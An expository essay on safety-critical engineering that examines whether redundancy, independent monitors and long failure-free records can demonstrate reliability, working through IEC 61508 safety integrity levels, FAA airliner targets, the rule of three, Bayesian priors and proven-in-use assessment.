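# Whether redundancy, independent monitors and long failure-free operation can show that a system is safe

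## What has to be shown before a system is called safe?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or cause large-scale damage. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, reactor protection systems and, more recently, driverless cars and some uses of AI models. No such system is perfectly safe, so its maker argues only that it will fail rarely enough for its intended use. A regulator, a customer or the public then decides whether to believe the argument. Makers tend to give the same three reasons: the system has backups, something independent monitors it, and it has run for a long time without a serious failure. The few terms needed to judge these reasons come mostly from aviation, nuclear power and the process industries.

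A nuclear reactor's shutdown system does nothing for nearly all of its life. When the temperature or pressure in the reactor passes a set limit, the system has to drop neutron-absorbing rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. Suppose it has two parts, which engineers call channels, that can each do this alone. One is a computer that reads one set of sensors, and the other is a bank of hard-wired relays that reads another set.

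### How often, and how sure

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of continuous operation, or per mile for cars. It suits an aircraft's flight controls, which work from takeoff to landing. It is poorly suited to the shutdown system, because a broken system looks the same as a working one when nobody needs the rods. The better measure for that system is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a system fails to act correctly when it is called on. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, gives much the same reason why industry uses both measures, which is that a rarely used safety function may sit idle for years.

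Multiplying the second measure by how often demands come gives the rate of accidents. If the shutdown system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the plant needs one emergency shutdown a year, the system will fail to shut the plant down once in 10,000 years on average. At a badly run plant that needs ten a year, the same system will fail once in 1,000 years on average.

Both measures describe the system in use, while confidence describes how strongly the evidence supports a claim about them. Suppose the shutdown system would fail only once in a million demands, and its maker claims that it fails less than once in 10,000. Before any tests, the claim is true but there is little reason to believe it. After 50,000 realistic test demands without a failure, confidence in the claim exceeds 99 percent, although the system is no more reliable than before. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating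 Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives 95 and 99 percent as the usual levels. Confidence of 95 percent means that if the system missed the target, at least 19 out of 20 such series of tests would have included a failure. Engineers often shorten this, as Ladkin does, to a 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, but that chance also depends on what one believed before the test.

So a claim such as "fewer than one failure in a million hours" is incomplete until someone adds how sure they are, and why.

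### The targets

The best-known safety target is the one for airliners. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines catastrophic failure conditions as those that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Each such condition, such as losing all pitch control, must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. This limit applies to each condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

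The limit of one failure per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition has a fairly rough origin. In the 1960s the British authority responsible for certifying Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That allowed one per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed, without counting, that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each one a hundredth of the allowance.

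A billion hours is about 114,000 years, though a fleet accumulates hours faster than a single machine. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours before it retires, the fleet flies 60 million hours. A failure at exactly the permitted rate of one per billion hours has about a 6 percent chance of happening at least once in that time. This fits the verbal version of the target, which is that nobody should expect the failure in the whole working life of all aircraft of the type.

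The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. One in a billion is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen, and as a rule no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable it is.

Outside aviation, the general reference is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. It grades those functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below are as Intertek gives them, with hourly failure rates converted to years.

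| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use | Average running time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
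| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The two scales roughly agree for a function that meets about one demand a year, because a year has 8,760 hours, which is close to 10,000. On either scale, SIL 3 then means a failure roughly every thousand to ten thousand years. The strict end of SIL 4 matches the airliner figure. These bands come from the 2010 edition. The IEC (2026) closed voting on 13 November on a third edition, whose scope includes a clarification on artificial intelligence.

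### Parts that wear out and designs that are wrong

Some failures are caused by physical deterioration, as when a valve corrodes and sticks or a relay's contacts burn. These failures are random. Two identical relays from the same batch will fail at different times, but testing a few hundred gives a usable failure rate for the rest. A design fault is a mistake in specification, software or design. It is present in every copy from the first day and causes failure whenever its triggering conditions occur. Hardware can also have design faults, and complicated chips do. All software faults are design faults, because nothing in software corrodes or burns out.

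A program's failures can be given a probability because the inputs it will meet are uncertain. The program itself behaves predictably: given the same readings and the same starting state, the shutdown computer will produce the same output every time, right or wrong. Butler and Finelli, in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that to this extent software reliability is meaningless, because a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But suppose the program mishandles one case, a fast pressure rise in the same second that a temperature sensor drops out. The fault is permanent, but it causes a failure only when the plant runs into that combination, and whether that happens this year is a matter of chance.

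If inputs are drawn independently and a program has the same probability *p* of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one failure over *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about *np* when *np* is tiny. A flight control program that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure on that flight to one in a billion, *p* can be at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or fewer than three wrong answers in a million billion.

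The probability of failure, *p*, depends on both the program and the conditions in which it is used. The mix of situations a system meets in use, with how often each occurs, is its operational profile. If the operators change the fuel or start running the reactor at part load, the profile changes, and *p* can change with it even if the code stays the same.

Testing also reveals less about software than about physical structures. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, attributes the difference to continuity. A beam that holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will hold fifteen, so engineers can infer a lot from a few measurements, but a program that handles the inputs 10 and 20 correctly may still fail on 15.

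Standards deal with this in different ways. Ladkin points out that IEC 61508 treats software failures as systematic, not random. Its numerical requirements apply to the random failures of whole safety functions, and it sets no explicit ones for the software inside them. He is careful not to endorse the distinction. It makes little difference to people near a reactor whether the control rods failed to drop because of a burnt contact or a software error, so they want a figure that includes both.

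### Backups, monitors and the safety case

The shutdown system has two channels, although one would be enough. Redundancy means having more channels than a function needs, so that the function survives the loss of some. The system also has diversity, because one channel is a computer and the other is made of relays. This difference in design is meant to make the channels less likely to share faults.

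Redundant channels do not necessarily fail independently. Two channels fail independently when the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails, and only then does multiplying their failure probabilities give the probability that both fail. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several channels. The FAA's examples include fires, leaking fluids, lost power, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements or maintenance. The FAA also defines redundancy as having more than one *independent* means of doing something, so its definition includes independence, the hardest part of the claim to show. It seems clearer to use "redundancy" only for the number of channels and to treat independence as something still to be shown.

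A monitor is a separate component that checks another component's behaviour and can raise an alarm or trigger an override. In the reactor, it might be a small unit that compares the sensor readings with the position of the rods and sounds a horn if the rods should have dropped but have not. An override is an action by a monitor or a person that replaces or stops what the main system is doing, such as an operator pressing the manual shutdown button after hearing the horn.

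A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Research Council calls its version a dependability case and insists that it state explicitly which properties are claimed, to what level, and under what assumptions about the system's surroundings. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries, calls for evidence about the product, the process that produced it and the competence of the people involved. For software that already exists, convincing operating experience may add support. Testing the finished code is not enough by itself. The task force considers its positions applicable to AI in nuclear plants too.

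### The three arguments at their strongest

All three are legitimate methods. The FAA lists backup systems, proven reliability and the indication of failures among eleven techniques of fail-safe design, but it warns that one technique alone is seldom adequate.

The case for backups is that nobody can test a system for a billion hours, but engineers can feasibly show that a single channel fails no more than once in a thousand demands. If two such channels fail independently, both will fail together on no more than one demand in a million. Butler and Finelli reject this reasoning for software but grant that it has worked against physical failures, where it lets engineers build extremely reliable systems out of less reliable parts. The FAA expects manufacturers to analyse what might defeat the independence, from a burst tyre to a shared error in the specification, and it counts any set of failures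 that nobody can show to be independent as a single failure.

Monitors rely on the idea that checking a system's output is easier than producing it. A monitor on a flight computer only has to recognise when a command would take the aircraft outside safe limits, and that job may be simple enough for people to examine the whole monitor. An accident then requires the main system to err and the monitor to miss the error. Monitors also check the backups, because a backup that has failed unnoticed gives no protection. The FAA gives an example of an aircraft function with two parts. If checks ensure that a hidden fault is present in one part at most a thousandth of the time, and the other part fails once in a million flight hours, the two faults will coincide at most about once in a billion flight hours.

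A long record of failure-free operation can be used as evidence without a theory of how the system works inside, and it covers combinations of circumstances that no engineer thought of testing. Ladkin describes a common scenario in which a client wants to run a SIL 3 function on an existing operating system and has detailed logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. That is more than 11,000 years and, by arithmetic alone, more than SIL 3 requires. Ladkin still doubts the claim because of what the past use would have to share with the new one. The FAA accepts service history as evidence within limits. It says that for simple, conventional equipment, satisfactory service on many aircraft may be sufficient if the design and operating conditions are closely similar.

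The arguments are most persuasive in combination, but the combined figure depends on failures being independent. Suppose a few thousand failure-free demands support a failure probability of one in a thousand for each channel of the shutdown system. If the two channels fail independently, both will fail on one demand in a million. If a monitor and an alert operator together rescue nine out of ten of those cases, one demand in ten million goes unmet, which at one demand a year is one in ten million years. Nobody can observe the system for long enough to check this figure, which comes from multiplication. If the engineers who wrote the specification put the same wrong temperature limit into both channels and the monitor, the true probability of failure is at least the chance of meeting a situation where that limit matters.

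## How much does a long run without failure prove?

A short calculation shows how long a system must run without failure to support a given claim about its reliability. It assumes a constant failure rate, so the system is as likely to fail in an hour next year as in an hour today, whatever has happened in between.

### The rule of three

If a system has a failure rate of *r* per hour and its running time of *t* hours is divided into *n* short slices, the chance of a failure in each slice is about *rt*/*n*. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e⁻ʳᵗ as the slices get shorter, where e is about 2.718. A system that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 hours and a 5 percent chance of surviving 3,000.

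An assessor knows the record and has to infer the failure rate from it. A clean record has a 5 percent chance when exp(−*rt*) = 0.05, which makes *rt* the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, and *r* about 3/*t*. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the assessor can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*t*. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/*t*, because the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6.

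The same reasoning works for demands, so after *n* demands without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the probability of failure per demand is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who read reports of zero complications, or who have not yet had a disaster of their own. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death still cannot rule out a death rate of 3 percent.

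The figure 3/*t* is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system that will never fail has a clean record after *t* hours, but a system that fails on average once in 10*t* hours also has one nine times out of ten, so we can't tell them apart from the record. The system has to run ten times as long without failure to support a claim ten times as strong.

Ladkin applies the rule to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. The table gives his figures for 95 percent confidence, with the airliner target added and the hours converted to calendar time for copies that run day and night.

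| Target | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |
| One failure in a billion hours | – | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

These figures are only enough to place a system at the lenient end of each band. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's own table, from an annex, whose figures are generally ten times higher because they correspond to the strict end. Ladkin's client had logged 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, which is more than three times what SIL 3 needs by Ladkin's table but a third of what it needs by the annex.

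For one failure in a billion hours, even 10,000 units running day and night would need 34 years without a single failure among them.

### When the run is broken

One failure in *t* hours raises the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate only from 3/*t* to about 4.7/*t*. If the failure rate is *r* per hour, the chance of seeing no more than one failure in that time is exp(−*rt*) × (1 + *rt*), which drops to 5 percent when *rt* is about 4.7. The maker can get back to the original claim by making the whole run about 58 percent longer, provided there is no second failure.

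That arithmetic assumes the system doesn't change, but no one wants to license a reactor protection system with a known fault. Engineers fix the fault and test again, and someone must decide how long the second test should be. Littlewood and Wright (1997) took up this problem in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, after one of them joined discussions about the software in a reactor's main protection system. The utility had offered to run the software through 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. About 4,600 failure-free demands are enough for 99 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands.

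If the system failed, the proposal was to repair it and restart the same test from the beginning. A system that gets unlimited attempts will eventually pass, even if nobody repairs anything, so this rule is less strict than it seems, although it gives no credit for the demands handled before the failure. Littlewood and Wright instead count the failure against the system. If it comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version has to handle another 5,635 without a failure, while 2,033 more are enough if it comes on the last demand of the test.

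They give no credit for the repair, because the fault the engineers removed may have contributed almost nothing to the probability of failure. They also admit that their method leaves out the possibility that the repair made things worse.

Some cautious assessors would treat a failure far more harshly than others. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) compares four versions of a conservative assessment. All four require the same number of correct classifications if there are no failures. But in one version, no finite number of further successes brings confidence back to 95 percent after a single failure.

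### Even odds

Confidence describes how often a test would catch a bad system, but a plant's operator usually wants to know the chance that this particular system will get through the next year without failing. To calculate that chance, the assessor needs a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated it for an assessor who has no useful prior belief and so begins by treating every rate as equally likely.

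If the rate is *r*, the chance of the clean run that the assessor has just seen is exp(−*rt*). By Bayes' theorem, the assessor's belief in each rate after the run is proportional to that number. Scaling it so that the probabilities add up to one gives *t* × exp(−*rt*). For any given rate, the chance of surviving a further *s* hours is exp(−*rs*). The assessor does not know the rate, and so averages over all of them:

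∫₀^∞ exp(−*rs*) × *t* exp(−*rt*) d*r* = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the result is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the assessor should give only even odds to another 1,000 hours without one.

Better odds require a much longer record. For a 99 percent chance of surviving *s* hours, *t* has to be 99 times *s*. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies 60 million hours before it retires, so an assessor who wanted 99 percent odds that a given failure would not happen in that time would first have to see almost 6 billion hours without that failure.

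This result is consistent with the rule of three. The same assessor would be 95 percent sure, from 1 − exp(−3), that the rate is below 3/*t*. So for someone who starts from this prior, the engineers' shorthand is literally correct, and there is a 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Littlewood and Wright prove that the Bayesian and classical results match exactly for continuous operation. When operation is counted in demands, the two methods differ by a single demand.

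The prior is open to criticism because it gives as much weight to rates between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as to all rates below one an hour. That is implausible for equipment that anyone would consider installing, and Littlewood and Strigini call the prior rather unrealistic. The obvious alternative gives each tenfold range of rates the same weight. But when no failures have been observed, the total weight near a rate of zero is infinite, so the formula no longer yields a probability.

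They argue that the choice rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of ten unless the assessor starts with very strong beliefs, which need evidence of their own. In one of their examples, an assessor gives a system even odds of running for a million hours without failure after a test of only 1,000 hours, but had already put the chance at 46 percent before the test.

A failure also adds more to the required running time when the requirement is a chance of future survival instead of a confidence bound on the failure rate. After one failure, the chance of getting through another *s* hours is the square of *t*/(*t* + *s*), so keeping it at 99 percent takes about twice the total running time needed with no failures. A 99 percent confidence bound takes 44 percent more. Littlewood and Wright prefer to set the requirement as a chance of survival. Being 99 percent sure that a protection system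 fails less than once in a thousand demands leaves a 1 percent chance that it is worse, with no limit on how much worse.

### A test that lasts a million years

The best-known figures on test length come from Butler and Finelli. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's hourly figure. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. With ten copies the wait is 114,000 years, with 100 it is 11,400, and with 10,000 it is 114. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that makers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

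A test that ends at the first failure also can't reliably separate good systems from bad ones. Butler and Finelli therefore designed a test with a 5 percent chance of rejecting a system that meets the target and about a 1 percent chance of accepting one that is ten times worse. It ends at the third failure, which takes an average of 342 years with 10,000 copies of the system.

That figure is somewhat too high. By their own criterion, a system passes once its copies have run for a total of about 8.2 billion hours with fewer than three failures, so the testers could stop after 93 years.

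### Extrapolating from faults already fixed

Most programs fail often at first, and the gaps between failures grow longer as programmers test and fix them. A reliability growth model fits a curve to those gaps to estimate how reliable the latest version is. If this worked for very rare failures, it would avoid the limit set by the rule of three, because it uses the whole history of debugging and not only the failure-free hours at the end.

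Testing can show that a program meets a modest reliability target, but with decreasing returns. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives figures for a military-style command and control program. By its 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 seconds, and a model's estimate of the average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as long, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 seconds.

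Faults that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first. The ones that remain are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood cites E. N. Adams's 1984 analysis of large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli assumed in the models' favor that the curve holds all the way down to the target. They used six programs from an earlier NASA experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. The fitted curve drops by a factor of about four with each fix, so the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only once in about 100 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, testers would need some 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs,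 finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Waiting for one failure in the finished program would take 1.14 million years, so extrapolation shortens testing by a factor of about three for the first program and 25 in the best case.

Even when the required amount of testing is feasible, nobody can be sure that the last fix worked. Growth models generally assume that repairs succeed, or at least that good and bad ones average out. But a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and the failures recorded before it contain no information about its effect. For safety-critical software, Littlewood considers it prudent to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the hours since the repair, which means the assessor has to use the rule of three again.

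### Fleets

A large fleet accumulates hours much faster than a single machine, which the table above allows for, but even a fleet of aircraft doesn't fly enough hours to show that the target has been met. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies its 60 million hours without a given failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is one in 20 million hours, fifty times the target rate. If the true rate were ten times the permitted one, the fleet would still have about a 55 percent chance of retiring without that failure.

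A fleet's operating hours also come too late to inform the decision to put a system into service, because passengers are already on board while the evidence builds up. Littlewood notes that some systems have proved extremely reliable in service, but their makers could not have shown this in advance by testing.

Daniels and Tudor object to adding together the hours run by different copies, because a million copies that each run for one hour provide no evidence that the software can run for two. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it were started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without trouble and then fail on 29 February 2020. If 10,000 copies were started on the same day, they would collect 350 million failure-free hours, enough for SIL 4 by Ladkin's table, before all failing on that date.

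They conclude that the constant-rate model is unjustified for most software and makes the software look more reliable than it is. Ladkin accepts the model for some systems, such as protection systems that return to the same starting state after every demand. The disagreement is therefore about how often failure-free hours count in full as evidence. Neither position supports a stronger claim than the rule of three allows.

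Software updates further reduce the hours that count. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change to the software unless the maker can justify keeping the earlier hours. If 10,000 units run day and night and receive new software every month, each version runs for about 7.3 million hours in total, which supports a claim of one failure in 2.4 million hours at best. This problem particularly affects AI systems. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt accelerated testing and reliability growth methods to these systems, but say that systems that change so quickly also urgently need new measurements.

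### Faster tests

Testers can also try to simulate many years of use in a short time. For a mechanical part, they raise the load or temperature so that it wears out early, then calculate how long it would last in normal use. Littlewood and Strigini note that this calculation depends on knowing which stress causes the failures, and on the continuity that software lacks. A program that survives ten times its normal workload may still fail on an unusual combination of ordinary inputs.

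Searching directly for inputs that cause trouble finds faults faster than waiting for them to occur, but it does not give a failure rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains that an input that makes a program fail proves that failure is possible, but does not show whether it happens more often than the requirement allows. Sampling inputs at random does give a rate, but if only one input in 10,000 causes a failure, testers may need many thousands of runs to see one.

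The remaining option is to supply realistic inputs faster than they arrive in service. Butler and Finelli worked out when this helps. For a system that just meets its target, the expected test time to the first failure is *RKT*/*P*, where *R* is the time needed to test one input, *K* is the number of inputs per hour in service, *T* is the length of a mission in hours and *P* is the permitted probability of failure per mission. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is one in a billion over ten hours, the expected test time is 1.14 million years for a system that takes ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that takes one input an hour, and 16 days for one that takes one input a month.

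So systems that act rarely gain most. A flight control computer takes at least ten inputs a second, and testers cannot change that rate. Butler and Finelli also argued that slower systems usually do more work on each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, which weakens the part of the argument about running time. A data centre running 10,000 simulations of an old flight control program, each at 1,000 times its original speed, would complete 3 billion simulated hours in less than two weeks. A safety claim based on those hours would depend on the simulator producing situations that arise once in a billion hours about as often as they arise in reality, and no one has a record long enough to check that it does.

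### Which targets are within reach

Shutdown systems are the most favourable case, because a demand that comes once a year in service may take only minutes to simulate. Showing with 99 percent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure, and showing no more than once in 10,000 requires about 46,000. If each demand takes ten minutes, the larger test occupies one simulator for about 320 days. Littlewood reports that engineers ran statistical tests of this kind on the protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry cited by Littlewood and Strigini, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

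For systems that work continuously, how much a failure-free run can show depends on how many copies a maker can run and for how long without changing them. A thousand copies running for a year without failure can support SIL 2. SIL 3 requires more than three years with the same thousand copies, or a product that is already in wide use. A maker cannot run enough copies for long enough to show SIL 4 or the airliner target before a system enters service, and for most aircraft types the airliner target cannot be shown afterwards either.

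In a 1992 draft quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, the committees that write the standard for airliner software reported that they had looked for a way to set numerical limits on the probability of software errors. They found no method that gave enough confidence and left the numbers out. The 2011 edition still warns against assigning failure rates to software based on how strictly its makers developed it.

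## When does a past record count for future use?

The rule of three turns any failure-free record into a bound on the failure rate, but that bound describes the system as it was used during that period. It applies to future use only if the operational profile, the software and its surroundings all stay the same, every failure was noticed and recorded, and the trials are independent. Independence here means that, for a given failure rate, the outcome of one trial does not change the chance of failure in the next.

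Suppliers sometimes offer operating hours as their only evidence. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, describes studying one such claim for the US nuclear regulator between 2008 and 2010. A company argued that its software could be used in new power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. A single copy running for fifty years accumulates about 438,000 hours, which is enough for SIL 1 by Ladkin's table but about a seventh of what SIL 2 needs. Many copies would give more hours, but an assessor would still have to ask who was looking for failures during that time and how often the software had changed.

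### An operating system with 100 million hours

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains why applying the formula to the hours logged by Ladkin's client generally won't work.

Ladkin offers a simple counterexample to the assumption of a constant failure rate. If a fault has already set off a crash that will happen in a few microseconds, the chance of failure in that time is one. In the first few microseconds after start-up, it is practically zero, because nobody would be using a system that crashed then. The counterexample relies on knowing the system's internal state, which an assessor with only a log does not know, so it is not decisive. Ladkin accepts that someone could probably patch it.

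Treating everything from start-up to shutdown as one trial makes it at least plausible that the success of one run doesn't affect the next. But the input to each trial is then everything the system received during the run, including the relative timing. The same sequence is very unlikely to occur twice, so the log holds a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, each of them once. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the record would count only if the future use consisted of exactly those sequences, and they cannot see how anyone would show that.

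Their conclusion is stricter than the statistics require. The logged runs only have to be a fair sample of the runs that the new application will produce. A pollster, similarly, doesn't need the same thousand voters to turn up on election day, as long as the sample came from the right population. The client can't easily show that the logged runs are a fair sample either, because they reflect what earlier users were doing, and the new application will use the operating system in its own way.

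Restarting a system may not give it a fresh start. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story about the Linux kernel, which leaves some memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random number generator. When someone cleared that memory to tidy up, the generator stopped working properly. The generator needs the leftover contents, which also carry something over from one run to the next.

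Protection systems that reset after every demand avoid most of these problems, and some software with memory can qualify too. For example, a controller that acts when a temperature rises too fast has to store earlier readings. An assessor can treat it as two parts, one that calculates the rate of rise and one that acts when the rate passes a limit. The second part needs no memory, so each use of it can count as a separate trial. The maker still has to prove that the software always starts from the same state, or identify every exception and leave it out of the count.

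### How close the match has to be

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the past and future profiles must be identical, not just similar. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, in which the software stops doing its normal job. The supplier leaves this mode out of the operating history as irrelevant. If a new application matches that history except that it occasionally sends the combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two profiles differ at only one point.

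The old and new demand profiles don't have to be identical, but any difference has to be small compared with the claimed probability of failure. Suppose a fraction *d* of the demands in the new use are of kinds that never arose in the old one, and the rest follow the old pattern. The record contains no evidence about the new kinds, so in the worst case the system fails on all of them, and its probability of failure can be as high as the old figure plus *d*. To carry over a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, the assessor needs to know that *d* is well below one in 10,000, or needs other evidence about how the system handles the unfamiliar demands. Few operators know their profile that precisely. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4, as a case where a small change was catastrophic.

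### Unchanged software in unchanged surroundings

Software can depend on things in its surroundings that nobody thought to list. Ladkin and Littlewood describe an assessment in which the developer assured the assessors that the software did not depend on GPS signals. It had no use for location, and the developer had tried to avoid such a dependency. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. No amount of earlier operation with a GPS signal present would have revealed this weakness, and nobody would have thought to log the signal as a condition of use.

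Conditions can also change inside the software while the code stays the same. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that counts the demands it handles, using a counter with a maximum of 65,535. After 65,535 demands without a failure, the program's record is long enough by Ladkin's table to support SIL 4 with 99 percent confidence. But the next demand will reset the counter to zero and produce a wrong output.

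They would also limit any claim to the hardware used for the test. Their rule of restarting the count after an update is a problem for driverless cars, because the makers pool miles from many software releases.

### Failures that nobody noticed

The rule of three applies to all failures that happened, and a log may omit some of them. If operators notice only a fraction *q* of failures, at random, then *t* hours with no logged failures support a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(*qt*) instead of 3/*t*. If they notice one failure in ten, the bound is ten times higher.

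Harmless failures are easy to miss. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a sensor glitch that looks like a temperature spike in a chemical reactor. The safety function should open a relief valve and start emergency cooling. If it doesn't, nothing bad happens, because the temperature was normal. The failure still counts in full against the function's reliability, but an operator may have no reason to record it. One failure can also hide another that happens at the same time.

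When a monitor overrides another system, it may be hard to tell whether a failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad) discusses a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and the car stays safe, the outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, including how other road users might have reacted. Their conclusion then depends on the simulation, and the paper's calculations don't include the uncertainty this introduces.

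### When a clean record counts against a system

Test outcomes often come in clusters. A car that drives into bad weather may make several mistakes in a row, and a program with a corrupted internal state may keep failing until someone restarts it. Successes can also cluster if testers happen to choose a run of easy inputs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out what happens when an assessor allows for such clustering.

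Their model has two unknown quantities. One is *x*, the overall probability that a test fails. The other is *λ*, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If *λ* equals *x*, the tests are independent, and if *λ* is larger, outcomes cluster. The chance of *n* successes in a row is

(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − *λ*)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

When the tests are independent, this reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ, which shrinks as the number of tests grows. When *λ* is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, and the formula gives 1 − *x* for any number of tests. A system with an overall failure probability of one in a thousand would then have a 99.9 percent chance of passing a million tests.

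Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference. In this method, the assessor states only the prior beliefs that evidence can support, and the calculation gives the lowest confidence consistent with them. In their first example, the assessor starts out 75 percent sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on no more than one in 10,000. The table applies their formula to this case. The last column adds a 1 percent prior chance that the tests are positively correlated.

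| Failure-free tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with 1 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The last column falls because a long run of successes leads the assessor to give more weight to the possibility that the system is a worse one whose outcomes are perfectly correlated. Such a system would almost certainly get through a million demands without a failure, while a system that fails independently on one demand in 100,000 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of doing so. The assessor gave perfect correlation very little weight at the start, but after enough successes it fits the evidence far better.

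This collapse in confidence depends on how pessimistic the method is. The assessor has said nothing about rates below one in 100,000, so the calculation puts the whole 75 percent at exactly that rate. An assessor with good reason to think the true rate is much lower would see confidence fall later or not at all. Salako and Zhao show that confidence never falls if the assessor can justify some belief that the system has no faults, because a faultless system would also pass every test. Even then, with 70 percent prior confidence in a faultless system and the same 1 percent doubt, no number of clean tests raises confidence above 98.6 percent.

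A few failures among many successes can help because they rule out perfect correlation, under which tests either all succeed or all fail. In practice, perfect correlation could mean, for example, that the tests are all easy, that the test generator never reaches the inputs that cause failures, or that the checking program passes wrong answers. A failure shows that the tests can produce failures and detect them. In Salako and Zhao's driverless car example, the target is one fatal event per 100 million miles. Confidence eventually declines if there are no failures, but after a few failures it can rise towards certainty. This takes much more failure-free driving, especially if the failures came one after another. If the assessor's belief in positive correlation was at least as strong as the belief that the car met its design goal, a few isolated failures leave confidence at zero permanently.

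Testers could get this benefit without waiting for real failures. They could run a version with known faults through the same tests and check that the tests detect those faults.

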